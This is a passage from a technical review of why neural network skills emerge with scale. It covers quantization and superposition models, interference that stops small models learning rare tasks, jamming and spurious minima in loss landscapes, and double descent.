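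The estimated uncertainty is at least 0.2, so the two values are compatible, but the method is not very accurate. On the parity data, where the true exponent was −1.4, it gave about −1.1. The clusters are suggestive but do not establish that skill frequencies in language follow the required power law.

### What sets each skill's threshold

The quantization model assumes that skills appear abruptly. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derive the abruptness over training from a simple model of the parity tasks. In their model, the strength of skill k is a product of two weights, a_k and b_k, much like the network with weights u and v described earlier. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so growth is slow while both are small and then accelerates. If full strength is 1, the strength R_k at time T is

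R_k(T) = 1 / (1 + (1/R_k(0) − 1)·e^(−2ηp_kT))

where R_k(0) is the initial strength and η is the learning rate. This is an S-shaped curve. A skill that is half as frequent follows the same curve at half the speed, so the time at which a skill appears is proportional to 1/p_k.

The simple model starts with the skills built in, while a real network must discover them. Nam and colleagues allowed for this by fitting constants to networks trained on one skill, then using those constants to predict what would happen with five. They found that a skill took about 800 examples and four hidden neurons. For α = 0.6, these constants give the following thresholds:

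| Skill | Share of examples | Hidden neurons for full strength | Training examples needed | Training time relative to first skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.3% | 4 | 1,350 | 1 |
| 2 | 19.6% | 8 | 4,100 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 10.2% | 12 | 7,800 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 6.4% | 16 | 12,400 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 4.5% | 20 | 17,700 | 13.1 |

The number of neurons a network needs to learn a skill depends only on the skill's frequency rank, because more common skills take up neurons first. The amount of data and training time it needs depends on the frequency itself. A network with plenty of neurons can therefore lack a skill if it has seen too few examples or trained too briefly.

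The model predicts that each skill grows over a range of sizes rather than appearing instantly, because each of its four neurons adds a quarter of its strength. The fifth skill grows as the width goes from 16 to 20, a 25% increase, while the second needs a doubling, from 4 to 8. Researchers usually plot size on a logarithmic axis, where later skills look more abrupt even though each takes the same number of neurons.

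The predictions matched the trained networks fairly well, though skills took longer to reach full strength than the model predicted. Results varied much more between runs for width than for data or time, because networks sometimes used neurons for a rarer skill before a more common one. For the width experiments, Nam and colleagues switched to the Adam training algorithm to improve the chance of escaping nearly flat saddles that appear when a network has too few neurons. So even in this simple setting, the measured size threshold depends partly on how well training works. They also tested a transformer, but only over training time, and skills again appeared at times proportional to k^(α+1).

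Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved a similar result without assuming that the skills are separate from the start. The function to learn is a sum of P parts, each depending on the input along one direction, and the p-th part has strength a_p proportional to p^(−β). A network with m neurons starts with random directions and must learn the right ones. In principle, several parts could attract the same neuron.

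Early in training, the squared overlap s between a neuron and the direction it will eventually learn grows at a rate proportional to s². For one common choice of the function, this gives

s(t) = 1 / (1/s(0) − 8a_p t)

If s starts at 0.001, it reaches only 0.002 halfway through the waiting time, 0.01 after 90% of it and 0.1 after 99%, so almost all the visible progress comes at the end. The wait is shorter for stronger parts and for neurons that happen to start closer to the right direction.

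Ren and colleagues showed that m neurons can learn roughly the m strongest parts, up to a logarithmic factor. Ignoring such factors, the total loss is the sum of a term for width and a term for training time:

L ≈ m^(1−2β) + (t/t₀)^((1−2β)/β)

where t₀ is roughly the time at which the network learns the first part. For β = 0.8, the width term falls as m^(−0.6) and the time term as t^(−0.75).

In their simulation with 1,024 parts, the individual steps merged into a smooth curve that levelled off at a loss set by the network's width. The proof applies to two-layer networks with random Gaussian inputs and parts whose directions are at right angles to each other, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show that transformers trained on text work this way.

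### Power laws without discrete skills

A smooth power law is weak evidence for hidden steps, because superposition can produce a smooth power law without them. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues on features with different frequencies. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing weight decay, a training rule that normally shrinks the weights. When they reversed its sign, their version pushed the length of each feature's vector towards 1.

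Under weak superposition, the networks represented only the most frequent features. The loss was roughly proportional to the total frequency of the missing features, as in the quantization model. It followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did.

Under strong superposition, every feature had a direction, and the loss came from crosstalk. When many directions share m dimensions, their average squared overlap is at least about 1/m, however well the network arranges them. Doubling the width therefore halves the loss. Liu and colleagues found this 1/m law for a wide range of feature frequency distributions, including some that were not power laws, although the loss fell faster when the frequencies declined very steeply. In this regime, every feature becomes clearer as the network widens, and none needs a threshold size to appear.

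Guo and colleagues connected the two regimes. Below the critical width, some features are missing and the loss depends only weakly on the width, m. Above it, every feature is present and the loss falls roughly as 1/m. A larger network can therefore gain whole features while it is below the critical width, but above it, extra width only lets the network represent existing features more clearly.

Liu and colleagues report that four families of open language models show strong superposition and follow the 1/m law. A transformer's parameter count N grows roughly as its depth times the square of its width m, so if depth and width grow together, m is proportional to N^(1/3). Under the 1/m law, the loss then falls as N^(−1/3), close to the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34.

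This explanation also accounts for the Pythia tokens whose loss improved gradually, without assuming that each depends on many skills. It explains the abrupt ones less well. The toy network only stores features and reads them back, while carrying digits when adding numbers requires a calculation. Liu and colleagues leave out the transformer layers, where they expect most skill learning to happen. A language model could represent every digit clearly and still suddenly learn to carry.

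### Skills that share a structure

The quantization model also assumes that skills are independent and are learned in order of frequency. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) describe skills that depend on a common structure. They trained transformers on an artificial language with a grammar and type constraints, which specify the properties each thing can have. For example, a man can walk but a telephone cannot. The transformers also had to perform simple reasoning tasks on sentences in the language.

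Performance on several narrow tasks suddenly began to improve at about the same time, once the network had learned the grammar and the type constraints. Lubana and colleagues' definition of emergence requires several tasks to improve together as the network learns a structure they need, so a sharp rise on a single task is not enough.

They model the point of improvement as percolation, the sudden appearance of a large connected cluster as links are added to a graph. Here the graph links things to the properties they can have. With few links, it consists of small, isolated groups, most of which join up once the number of links passes a critical value.

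In a random graph of this type, the critical number of links is about the square root of the product of the number of things and the number of properties. With 1,000 things and 100 properties, the threshold is about 316 of the 100,000 possible links. Doubling both numbers doubles the threshold to about 632. The threshold therefore depends on the structure of the data, and Lubana and colleagues report that their percolation model predicts how the point of emergence shifts when they change that structure.

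The researchers varied how much data a network had seen, not its size, so these jumps over training do not show that a larger network would gain the same tasks together. But they show that how often a narrow task appears in the data can be a poor guide to when a network will learn it, because sentences unrelated to the task can teach the structure it depends on. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their model and suggest that skills might form a hierarchy in which some depend on others.

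## Why do small networks fail to learn rare skills?

In the parity experiments, narrow networks learned the common tasks but not the rare ones. The rare tasks may have been too hard for networks of that width, or the common tasks may have used all the capacity. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations. They first studied a linear toy network, for which they could prove what the best solution looks like, then trained language models with up to 4 billion parameters. They conclude that a small network may fail to learn a rare skill that it could represent, because common tasks compete for the same weights.

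### Loss that more data cannot remove

The argument starts from the scaling law, in which the data term B/D^β goes to zero with unlimited training data but the size term A/N^α stays, so a larger model has a lower minimum loss. With the original Chinchilla constants, a 13-billion-parameter model falls below the minimum loss of a 2.7-billion-parameter model after about 7 trillion tokens, and the smaller model cannot match that loss however much more text it trains on.

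The loss is an average, so a model with a lower loss must predict at least some of the data better, but the formula does not specify which data. The larger model could be slightly better everywhere, or equally good on common material and much better on rare material. Huang and colleagues also caution that power laws need not hold with infinite data, because researchers fit them to finite training runs. The scaling law therefore makes it plausible that a small model cannot learn some skills, but it does not show which ones.

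### Competition for space in a shared encoder

The toy network learns a mixture of up to 32 regression tasks, in which it predicts numbers. Each input x is a list of 1,024 random numbers, and task k makes up a share π_k of the examples. Each task's answer depends on x only through a few directions in the input space, called the task's features. No two tasks share a feature, and all the features are at right angles. A feature's strength, λ, is the squared error the network incurs on the feature's task by ignoring that feature.

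All tasks share a first layer, the encoder, which compresses x into N numbers. Each task has its own output layer, which computes the answer from those numbers. The tasks therefore compete only for space in the encoder.

If the encoder keeps feature j of task k, the loss on that task falls by λ_kj. Only a share π_k of the examples belong to the task, so the average loss falls by

u_kj = π_k λ_kj

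A feature's utility is its frequency multiplied by its strength. Huang and colleagues prove that the encoder with the lowest average loss keeps the N features with the highest utility. The remaining loss is the total utility of the other features.

The encoder cannot do better by pointing one of its directions between two features. A direction turned by an angle θ from a feature with utility u towards one with utility v removes u·cos²θ + v·sin²θ from the loss. This is a weighted average of u and v, so it never exceeds the larger one. The proof covers only linear networks, and networks with ReLUs can store more than N features in superposition.

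The quantization model assumes that networks learn the most useful skills first. In the toy network, this order follows from minimising the loss. A strong feature of a rare task can take precedence over a weak feature of a common one, so frequency alone does not determine the order. Huang and colleagues observed such reversals when they gave the tasks different levels of complexity.

The theorem describes the best encoder, which training might not find. To check, Huang and colleagues trained networks of 17 different widths on 32 tasks with one feature each. With the best encoder, the k-th most common task should first be learned at width k, and the results matched this to within the gaps between the widths tested. In runs with several features per task, the networks still did no better than a constant guess on tasks that did not fit into the encoder, even when training was extended from 100,000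 to 1 million steps.

### An example with two tasks

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the examples and a rare task 5%. Both have features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. These strengths add up to about 1.645, which is the loss on each task before the network has learned anything. The table shows each task's loss with the best encoder of each width, as a percentage of this starting value.

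| Width N | Feature added last | Utility of that feature | Average loss left | Rare-task loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First common | 0.950 | 42.2% | 100% |
| 2 | Second common | 0.238 | 27.8% | 100% |
| 3 | Third common | 0.106 | 21.4% | 100% |
| 4 | Fourth common | 0.059 | 17.8% | 100% |
| 5 | First rare | 0.050 | 14.7% | 39.2% |
| 6 | Fifth common | 0.038 | 12.4% | 39.2% |
| 10 | Second rare | 0.013 | 8.0% | 24.0% |

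Networks of width 1 to 4 learn nothing of the rare task. At width 5, the loss on the rare task falls by 61%, while the average loss falls by only 3% of its starting value. This drop in average loss is smaller than the drop at the previous width and larger than the drop at the next, so the average loss curve has no bump at width 5.

A network of width 1 trained only on the rare task would keep the same rare feature and cut the loss on that task by 61%. When the task is part of the mixture, the network needs a width of 5 to keep the feature, because four common features have a higher utility.

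The threshold rises as the task becomes rarer. If the rare task has frequency p, its first feature comes after every common feature for which (1 − p)/j² is greater than p. There are about 1/√p such features when p is small. The rare task first appears at width 10 when its frequency is 1%, and at width 32 when its frequency is 0.1%.

How sudden the gain is depends on how the task's strength is spread over its features. In this example, the network learns the second rare feature at width 10 and the third at width 16, so the skill improves slowly after the first step. If the rare task instead had only three features, each of strength 1, each would have a utility of 0.05. The network would learn all three between widths 4 and 7, going from no skill to a perfect score.

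### How common tasks undo rare learning

Huang and colleagues explain what happens during training by interference, in which weight updates for common tasks undo what the network has learned about a rare one. The strength of these updates depends on how much of the common tasks remains unlearned. If δ is the part of the average loss that still comes from the common tasks, the gradient of those tasks with respect to the encoder has a length of at most

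2√(u₁δ)

where u₁ is the highest utility among the common features. As the network learns the common tasks, δ shrinks and their updates must weaken. The formula gives only an upper limit, however, so a large δ allows strong updates but does not guarantee them.

Consider the network of width 4 in the example, with all four directions on common features. An example of the rare task turns the fourth direction by a small angle θ towards the first rare feature. The network gains some of the rare feature but loses some of the fourth common one, so the average loss changes by

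(0.059 − 0.050)·sin²θ

This is positive, so the turn increases the average loss. The next updates, which come mostly from the common task, reverse the turn.

In a network of width 5, the most useful common feature left for the fifth direction has a utility of 0.038, compared with 0.050 for the rare feature. Turning that direction by an angle θ towards the rare feature changes the loss by (0.038 − 0.050)·sin²θ. This change is negative, so further updates increase θ. The critical width is the smallest width at which the weakest common feature in the encoder would have a lower utility than the rare feature.

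An even simpler case shows roughly how fast forgetting happens. Suppose two tasks each have one feature, the features are equally strong, and the encoder has a single direction. Let θ be the angle between that direction and the common task's feature. While θ is small, each update for the common task multiplies it by about 1 − 2η, and each update for the rare task by about 1 + 2η. With a learning rate of η = 0.01 and nine common examples for each rare one, the rare example increases the angle by 2%, and the nine common ones then reduce it by 17%. After 100 common examples in a row, only 13% of the angle is left. When Huang and colleagues simulated a network with two neurons, each neuron specialised in one task and neither task displaced the other.

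They also measured δ in the larger mixtures, where they defined the common tasks as the few most frequent ones that together made up at least 80% of the examples. In narrow networks, δ stayed high and the encoder contained no more information about the rarest task than a random encoder would. In networks wide enough to push δ below the value the theory predicts, the encoder represented the rarest task.

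### The same number of examples, further apart

A rare task also gives a network fewer examples to learn from, so a shortage of data might explain the failure. Huang and colleagues tested this by changing the spacing of the rare examples without changing their number. They left the rare task out of training for 64 to 1,280 steps and then put all the missing examples into one batch. After a gap of 1,280 steps, nearly 400 of the 512 examples in this batch came from the rare task.

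In narrow networks, the encoder learned some of the rare task from each batch that included it, then lost almost all of it before the next. Wider networks retained more and built on it. With longer gaps between these batches, every network retained less of the rare task by the end of training, but the decline was far steeper in narrow networks. The gaps hardly affected the common tasks.

The narrowest networks lacked the capacity for the rare task, so they would have failed however its examples were spaced. In a version with tasks of unequal complexity, medium-width networks learned the least useful task when the gaps between its examples were short and failed when they were long. The mixture of tasks was the same in both cases, so the best encoder was too. Neither a lack of capacity nor a lack of examples explains the difference, which supports the idea that forgetting between examples matters.

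### Rare tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues tested the idea in realistic training using OLMo, an open family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. They invented two tasks that ordinary text is unlikely to contain, because natural tasks appear in text in many forms, which makes them hard to count.

They chose 100 random tokens and gave each a hidden value from 0 to 99. Every example consists of two of these tokens followed by the answer. In the comparison task, the answer is one of two fixed tokens, depending on whether the first value is smaller than the second. In modular addition, the answer is the token for the sum of the two values, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, and the researchers kept half for testing. A model that had only memorised the training pairs would have to guess on the test pairs, and would be right about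 50% of the time on comparison and 1% on addition.

The researchers inserted the training examples into a large collection of ordinary text and trained models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens. Task frequency ranged from roughly 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. At the lowest frequency, a run of 50,000 batches contains about 5,000 examples, so each training pair appears about once.

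Larger models learned rarer tasks and also answered the test pairs correctly. Almost all the successes were in larger models trained at the higher task frequencies, according to *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills*, a press account in The Decoder. On modular addition, only larger models that frequently saw the task showed grokking.

Huang and colleagues compared models at the point where they had reached the same loss on ordinary text, because a small model might score lower simply by learning everything more slowly. When the comparison task appeared 10 to 100 times per batch, models of all sizes had about the same loss on it, so size only affected how quickly they learned. At one example per batch, the smaller models fell behind one after another. Their loss on the task levelled off at a different value for each size, while their loss on ordinary text continued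 to fall.

At that frequency, larger models also had a lower task loss for the same amount of computation. Size therefore made a difference by itself, whereas in the GPT-3 results the improvement could have come from extra parameters or extra computation.

### Features and gradients inside the models

Huang and colleagues examined the models' internals to test whether the models had learned the structure of the tasks. In a model that had learned comparison, a single direction in the first layer's output represented the order of the 100 tokens. When the researchers replaced a token's position along that direction with another token's, the model gave the answer for the new token 96% of the time. This is good evidence that the model used the order instead of recalling individual pairs.

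For modular addition, they counted Fourier modes, wave patterns that repeat as the values wrap around from 99 to 0. Earlier research had found that networks use these patterns to add on a circle. For both tasks, models with more of the relevant structure scored higher on the test pairs, and larger models developed it faster. However, when they compared model sizes, modular addition appeared more than 3,000 times as often as the comparison task.

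They then measured interference from the gradients of a group of neurons important for the comparison task. They calculated the direction of weight change that would reduce the loss fastest, once for that task and once for ordinary text. They compared the two directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The average cosine was almost exactly zero in the model with 1 billion parameters, with a spread of 0.02, and 0.10 in the model with 20 million, with a spread of 0.09.

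Huang and colleagues attribute the higher figure to random collisions between ordinary text and the task. The average alone does not show forgetting, because if a positive cosine means that both gradients point the same way, learning from ordinary text would slightly help the task. The large swings from batch to batch are better evidence of forgetting, because they would disrupt whatever the small model had learned. Larger models also have more weights per neuron, and random directions are closer to perpendicular in higher dimensions. This may be why size reduces interference, but it also means that the small cosines could arise without a better arrangement of skills.

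The spacing experiment provides more direct evidence. Training included one comparison example in every batch, or ten every ten batches, and so on up to 100 every 100 batches, so the total number was always the same. Short gaps made almost no difference, but longer ones left the models with a higher loss on the task.

### Representing a skill and keeping it

A network that is too small to learn a rare skill may still be able to represent it but have a lower average loss without it, as in the toy models of superposition. In the two-task example, this is true at every width from 1 to 4, so training moves the network away from the rare skill.

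The comparison task fits this description, because small models made the same progress on it as large ones when it was frequent but stalled when it was rare. The models had the same architecture in both cases, so the failure at low frequency did not come from a limit on what they could represent. Modular addition is a weaker case. Only the larger models generalised on it, so the smaller ones may have been unable to represent it.

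Capacity is still part of the explanation, because a network with room for everything would have no competition between skills. But the size at which a network learns a skill depends on both the skill and the rest of the training data. Huang and colleagues expect that limits on what networks can represent and differences in how efficiently they learn from data also help explain scaling.

The language-model evidence is also limited. The two tasks have the same three-token format, whereas real skills such as carrying in addition take several steps. The smallest model had 8 layers while the others had 16, so it differed in depth as well as width. All the models used the same learning rate, which may have suited some sizes better than others. The five sizes were far apart, with a thirteenfold gap in parameters between the second and the third, so the experiment cannot show how suddenly a skill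 appears as models grow.

Huang and colleagues say they did not test over-trained models, which have seen far more text than is efficient for their size. This limitation matters most for the larger models. After 210 billion tokens, the 20-million-parameter model would already have seen about 7,000 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 20 for the most efficient use of computation.

### Does the order of the data matter?

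If small networks fail partly because of what happens during training, the order of the data could matter too. Harwani and Zheng (2026) tested this in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, a follow-up to the work of Huang and colleagues. They trained image classifiers first on pictures with random labels, then mostly on correct labels. Narrow networks ended up less accurate than networks of the same size that had correct labels from the start, but in wide networks the difference almost disappeared.

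The narrow networks could represent the correct labels well, so training first on random labels must have made the correct ones harder to learn. By the end of training, these networks had largely forgotten the random labels, but they still used many of the neurons that the random labels had activated. The result supports the broader claim that a small network can fail at something it could represent, but it is not a replication, because the experiment tested how well networks learn new material, not how well they retain rare examples.

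Harwani and Zheng also trained language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters. Models that began with code, mathematics, German or Finnish and later switched mainly to English had a higher final loss on English than models that began with English. A shortage of English could explain much of the difference, because these models spent only 37.5% of their training steps on English, compared with 87.5% for the English-first models. Harwani and Zheng consider each stage long enough for the models to converge, but even the largest model trained on only about 1.4 billion bytes of text.

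Replacing 30% of the training steps with English examples, starting from the first stage, recovered part of the lost performance and lowered the combined loss on both kinds of data. But it also raised the share of steps spent on English to about 56%, so the result does not separate the effect of order from that of quantity.

### Thresholds that longer training does not remove

An earlier study, *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025), provides stronger evidence on long training. The researchers mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They then trained Pythia models of different sizes on this mixture and tested whether the models could complete these facts.

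When 320,000 biographies made up a fixed share of the training data, models below a certain size recalled almost nothing from them. Above that size, accuracy quickly rose past 60%. This size threshold was lower when biographies made up a larger share of the data. Similar thresholds appeared when models had to calculate the slope of a line between two points, so the effect is not limited to memorised facts.

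A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing from biographies that made up 20% of its training data. Its accuracy stayed near zero even when Gu and colleagues extended training to 512 billion tokens, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times. A model of the same size reached 60% accuracy when biographies made up a larger share of the data. The model could therefore store a large part of the biographies, but it stored almost none of them when their share was 20%.

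They also measured how much training the 70-million-parameter model needed as the share of biographies shrank. At first, halving the share roughly doubled the number of steps. Below about 40%, it grew much faster, at least exponentially. In practice, a model this small will not learn the biographies at low shares, even if it might with unlimited training.

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing training to packing a knapsack. A model with limited capacity should spend each additional bit on whatever lowers the average loss most. General web text gives a high return at first, but the return falls as the model learns the more useful patterns. Rare facts become worth storing only when the return on web text has dropped below theirs. If the loss on web text falls as a power law with exponent α, the size needed to learn a fact of frequency f is proportional to

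(1/f)^(1/(α+1))

The two-task example follows the same rule. With N features, the remaining loss on the common task is roughly proportional to 1/N, so α is 1 and the width needed for the rare task grows as 1/√p.

In a test with biographies that appeared at different frequencies, the lowest frequency at which a model learned a fact fell as a power law in model size, with an exponent of 1.15 (the formula predicted 1.28). Using Wikipedia page views as a substitute for frequency, Gu and colleagues found that Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 models also roughly followed a power law. The exponent varied between model families, and page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training data.

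The knapsack explanation also accounts for why the biographies appear so abruptly. They are all equally frequent, so they become worth storing at about the same model size, like the three equally strong features in the two-task example. A skill whose parts differ widely in utility should appear more gradually.

This explanation assumes that training finds the best use of the network's capacity. That best use depends on the mixture of data and not on the spacing of the examples, so forgetting plays no part. We therefore cannot tell from the biography results whether interference was involved. The spacing experiments do suggest that interference matters, and they imply that a network can fail to learn a rare skill even when it is large enough that the best use of its capacity would include that skill.

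## What changes in the loss landscape once a network can fit its data?

The capacity explanation assumes that training finds a solution once a network is large enough to represent one. Researchers have tested this assumption mainly on small networks, adding parameters until training fits every example. Above this size, called the fitting threshold, gradient descent seems to stop getting stuck, but this change is less related to sudden capability gains than it first appears.

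### Training examples as constraints

*The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape* (Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, 2019) compares fitting a dataset to packing particles into a box. The particles repel each other only on contact, so while the box is fairly empty they can all stay apart and their total energy is zero. Above a critical density, some particles have to overlap, the energy becomes positive and the packing turns solid, which physicists call jamming. In the analogy, the network's weights correspond to the positions of the particles, the loss to the energy, a badly fitted example to an overlap, and the number of training examples per parameter (P/N) to the density.

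Each example belongs to one of two classes, with a label y of +1 or −1, and the network gives an output f. The constraint is that f must fall on the correct side of zero by a margin of at least 1/2. The shortfall is

Δ = 1/2 − yf

An example with a positive shortfall adds Δ²/2 to the loss, and any other example adds nothing. This is a version of the hinge loss. If y is +1, an output of 0.7 meets the constraint, while an output of 0.3 has the right sign but adds 0.02. An output of −0.1 has the wrong sign and adds 0.18.

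Geiger and colleagues trained networks with about 8,000 parameters on random points with random labels. Their order parameter, a quantity that is zero on one side of a transition and positive on the other, was N_Δ/N, the number of examples that miss the margin divided by the number of parameters. With fewer than 2.8 examples per parameter, no examples missed the margin. Above 2.9, the order parameter was about 0.75, which means that roughly a quarter of all examples missed it. Between 2.8 and 2.9, training had not settled even after 10 million steps.

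The loss, by contrast, rises continuously from zero, because the shortfalls are tiny just past the threshold. The number of misclassified examples also grows smoothly, and very slowly at first, because most of the examples that miss the margin are still on the correct side. Accuracy on the training data would therefore show no abrupt change. This is a serious obstacle to explaining sudden skills by jamming, because the scores that jump in language models are accuracies.

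### Why poor minima run out

A poor minimum is a local minimum with a loss above the lowest possible value. Geiger and colleagues argue that large networks have too few unmet constraints to form one.

At a smooth minimum, the loss cannot curve downwards in any direction. Its curvature has two parts. Each unmet example contributes upward curvature along a single direction in the space of weights, so N_Δ unmet examples can hold up at most N_Δ directions. The second part comes from the curvature of the network's own output, and it points downwards in some fraction C₀ of the N directions. A poor minimum therefore requires

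N_Δ ≥ C₀N

There can be no more unmet examples than examples, so N_Δ is at most P. If N is larger than P/C₀, no poor minimum is stable, and the fitting threshold N* must satisfy

N* ≤ P/C₀

For networks with tanh, a smooth activation function, the measured C₀ was about 0.43, so the limit is about 2.3P. For ReLU networks C₀ is 1/2, but their landscape has kinks, which can hold the weights in place like the bottom of a V. Kinks did this in 21–25% of the directions, which leaves at least a quarter of the directions for the unmet examples and gives N* ≤ 4P. At this limit, a thousand examples should need at most 4,000 parameters. On random data the measured threshold was about 350 parameters, less than a tenth of the limit.

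The argument is not a full proof. It assumes that C₀ stays above zero as networks grow, which Geiger and colleagues support with measurements and a non-rigorous calculation. It also counts only parameters that affect the output. If bad initial weights make a network give the same output for every input, training can get stuck however many parameters the network has.

Below the threshold, training ends at a positive loss, either because no weights fit all the data or because training fails to find them. The threshold shifted slightly with the training algorithm, which led Geiger and colleagues to suspect that the networks were in local minima. The fitting threshold may therefore be higher than the network size needed to represent a solution. Chen and Moore (2025), in *Zero loss guarantees and explicit minimizers for generic overparametrized Deep Learning networks*, separate whether a solution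 exists from whether training finds it. They construct zero-loss weights for sufficiently large networks without using gradient descent, and also find that added depth can make gradient descent less efficient.

### What moves the fitting threshold

Geiger and colleagues located the threshold by starting with a network that could fit the whole dataset and narrowing it until training failed. With random labels, the threshold N* grew in proportion to P. Network depth, input dimension and the choice between hinge loss and cross-entropy made little difference.

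Training time mattered more, because the proportional relation emerged only in long runs. In short runs on large datasets, some errors always remained, so no threshold appeared. The transition is also harder to locate with cross-entropy, because that loss reaches zero only if the weights grow without limit.

The threshold N* was much lower for real images than for random labels. The networks had to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection as even or odd, using ten numbers extracted from each image. The order parameter still jumped, this time to about 0.5, but N* grew more slowly than P. *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning* (Spigler, Geiger and colleagues, 2019) raises the possibility that N* levels off altogether. A network that has learned what makes a digit even can presumably fit many further examples without more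 parameters, so the number of examples is a poor measure of how much capacity structured data require.

Jamming could also produce jumps during training. Near the threshold, the shortfalls follow power laws like those in jammed packings, where many contacts can change at once in an avalanche. Geiger and colleagues suggest that a network near its threshold might start or stop fitting whole groups of examples in similar bursts. They inferred this from the distribution of shortfalls and did not observe the bursts.

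### Small students that get stuck

Small networks can get stuck even with unlimited data. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) trained a student network to copy a teacher made of k ReLU neurons. Each network added up the outputs of its neurons. They computed the average loss over all possible inputs exactly, so the students had no shortage of data. A student with n = k neurons could match the teacher perfectly by copying its weights.

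They ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each pair of sizes, with up to 20 neurons:

- With fewer than six neurons, students of the teacher's size always seemed to reach zero loss.
- From six neurons upwards, many students of the teacher's size got stuck, and the share that did so seemed to approach 100% as both networks grew.
- One extra neuron made failure much rarer.
- With two or more extra neurons, no student got stuck in a poor minimum.

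For a teacher with 18 neurons, two extra neurons add only 11% to the number of weights in the student. Safran and Shamir verified by computer that almost all of the stuck students had stopped next to a true local minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction, and were not just learning slowly. A modest increase in size therefore changes the outcome here, even though the smaller network could already represent the answer.

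*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar contrast. From 50 random starts, student networks of width 5 learned to copy a teacher network of width 4 only some of the time, while students of width 45 did so consistently. Networks with three hidden layers behaved similarly.

Reordering a network's neurons does not change its output, so a student of width 4 has 4! = 24 zero-loss solutions, which are isolated points. A fifth neuron can have an output weight of zero and any input weights, or it can duplicate one of the other four and share that neuron's output weight in any proportion. According to Şimşek and colleagues' formula, the 24 points then become 360 flat regions, all connected to each other.

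The extra neuron also creates more places where training can slow down or stop. A student of width 5 can behave like a width-3 network at a point where all the slopes of the loss are zero, and its five neurons can be arranged in many ways to do this. Şimşek and colleagues show that these regions far outnumber the zero-loss regions when a student has few extra neurons, and that the reverse is true when it has many. The count makes the experimental result plausible, but it does not give the probability that training ends in either kind of region. The analysis covers smooth activation functions, not ReLU.

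Adding neurons does not always remove every poor minimum. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) constructs a poor minimum that persists in ReLU student networks with two-dimensional inputs, however many neurons the student has. The teacher network has three neurons, pointing at 0°, 150° and 240°. The proof shows only that the minimum exists, and training may rarely reach it.

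Other recent work describes what determines success:

- **The teacher's structure.** In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026), students succeeded most often when the teacher's neurons were as dissimilar as possible. The initial similarity between student and teacher also predicted success better than chance.
- **The kind of minimum.** *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) sorts the poor minima of two-layer ReLU students into families, according to how many student neurons point in the opposite direction to a teacher neuron. Each family has its own loss value.
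- **The time needed.** *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) finds that the time a student spends on a plateau depends mainly on the teacher's complexity and only weakly on the student's width.

The last result applies to networks whose neurons square their inputs. If it also holds for other networks, extra width makes success more likely but does little to shorten the wait before performance jumps during training.

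### Double descent

Fitting the training data does not guarantee good predictions on new data. When Spigler and colleagues trained networks of increasing size on MNIST, the error on unseen digits fell, rose to a sharp peak at the fitting threshold, and then slowly fell again. This pattern is called double descent.

A linear model shows where the peak comes from. In *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, Lafon and Thomas (2021) predict a value that depends on 100 independent features, plus noise with a variance of 0.04. The model is trained on n = 40 examples and uses only p of the features. If several sets of weights fit the examples equally well, the one with the smallest weights is used, which is the solution gradient descent finds when it starts from zero.

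Let A be the sum of the squared true weights of the features that the model uses, and B the same sum for the features it leaves out, with A + B = 1. The average squared error on new examples is

(B + 0.04)(1 + p/(n − p − 1)) for p ≤ 38

A(1 − n/p) + (B + 0.04)(1 + n/(p − n − 1)) for p ≥ 42

Between these values the average error is infinite. The second column of the table is for true weights that are spread evenly over the features on average, as in Lafon and Thomas. The third column uses the same formula, but only the first ten features matter, all equally, and the model adds features in order.

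| Features used, p | Error, all features matter | Error, first ten matter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 3.21 | 0.17 |
| 38 | 25.7 | 1.56 |
| 40 | infinite | infinite |
| 42 | 25.4 | 1.69 |
| 50 | 3.04 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With 40 features and 40 examples, only one set of weights fits the data exactly. Those weights have to reproduce the noise and the effect of any missing features, so they can be enormous. With more features, there are many exact fits, and the one with the smallest weights is much less erratic. The first descent appears only in the third column, because in the second column each early feature adds more estimation error than it removes. In the third column, the largest model does worse than the one with ten features, so the second descent does not always lead to the best model.

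Part of this curve could be mistaken for a sudden gain. In the second column, the error falls by 88% between 42 and 50 features, and a researcher who tested no smaller models would not see that the error had risen before that. GPT-3's addition scores do not fit this pattern, since they were close to zero in the small models and rose with size. The peak also depends on training to the end. It disappeared when Spigler and colleagues used the lowest test error each network reached during training.

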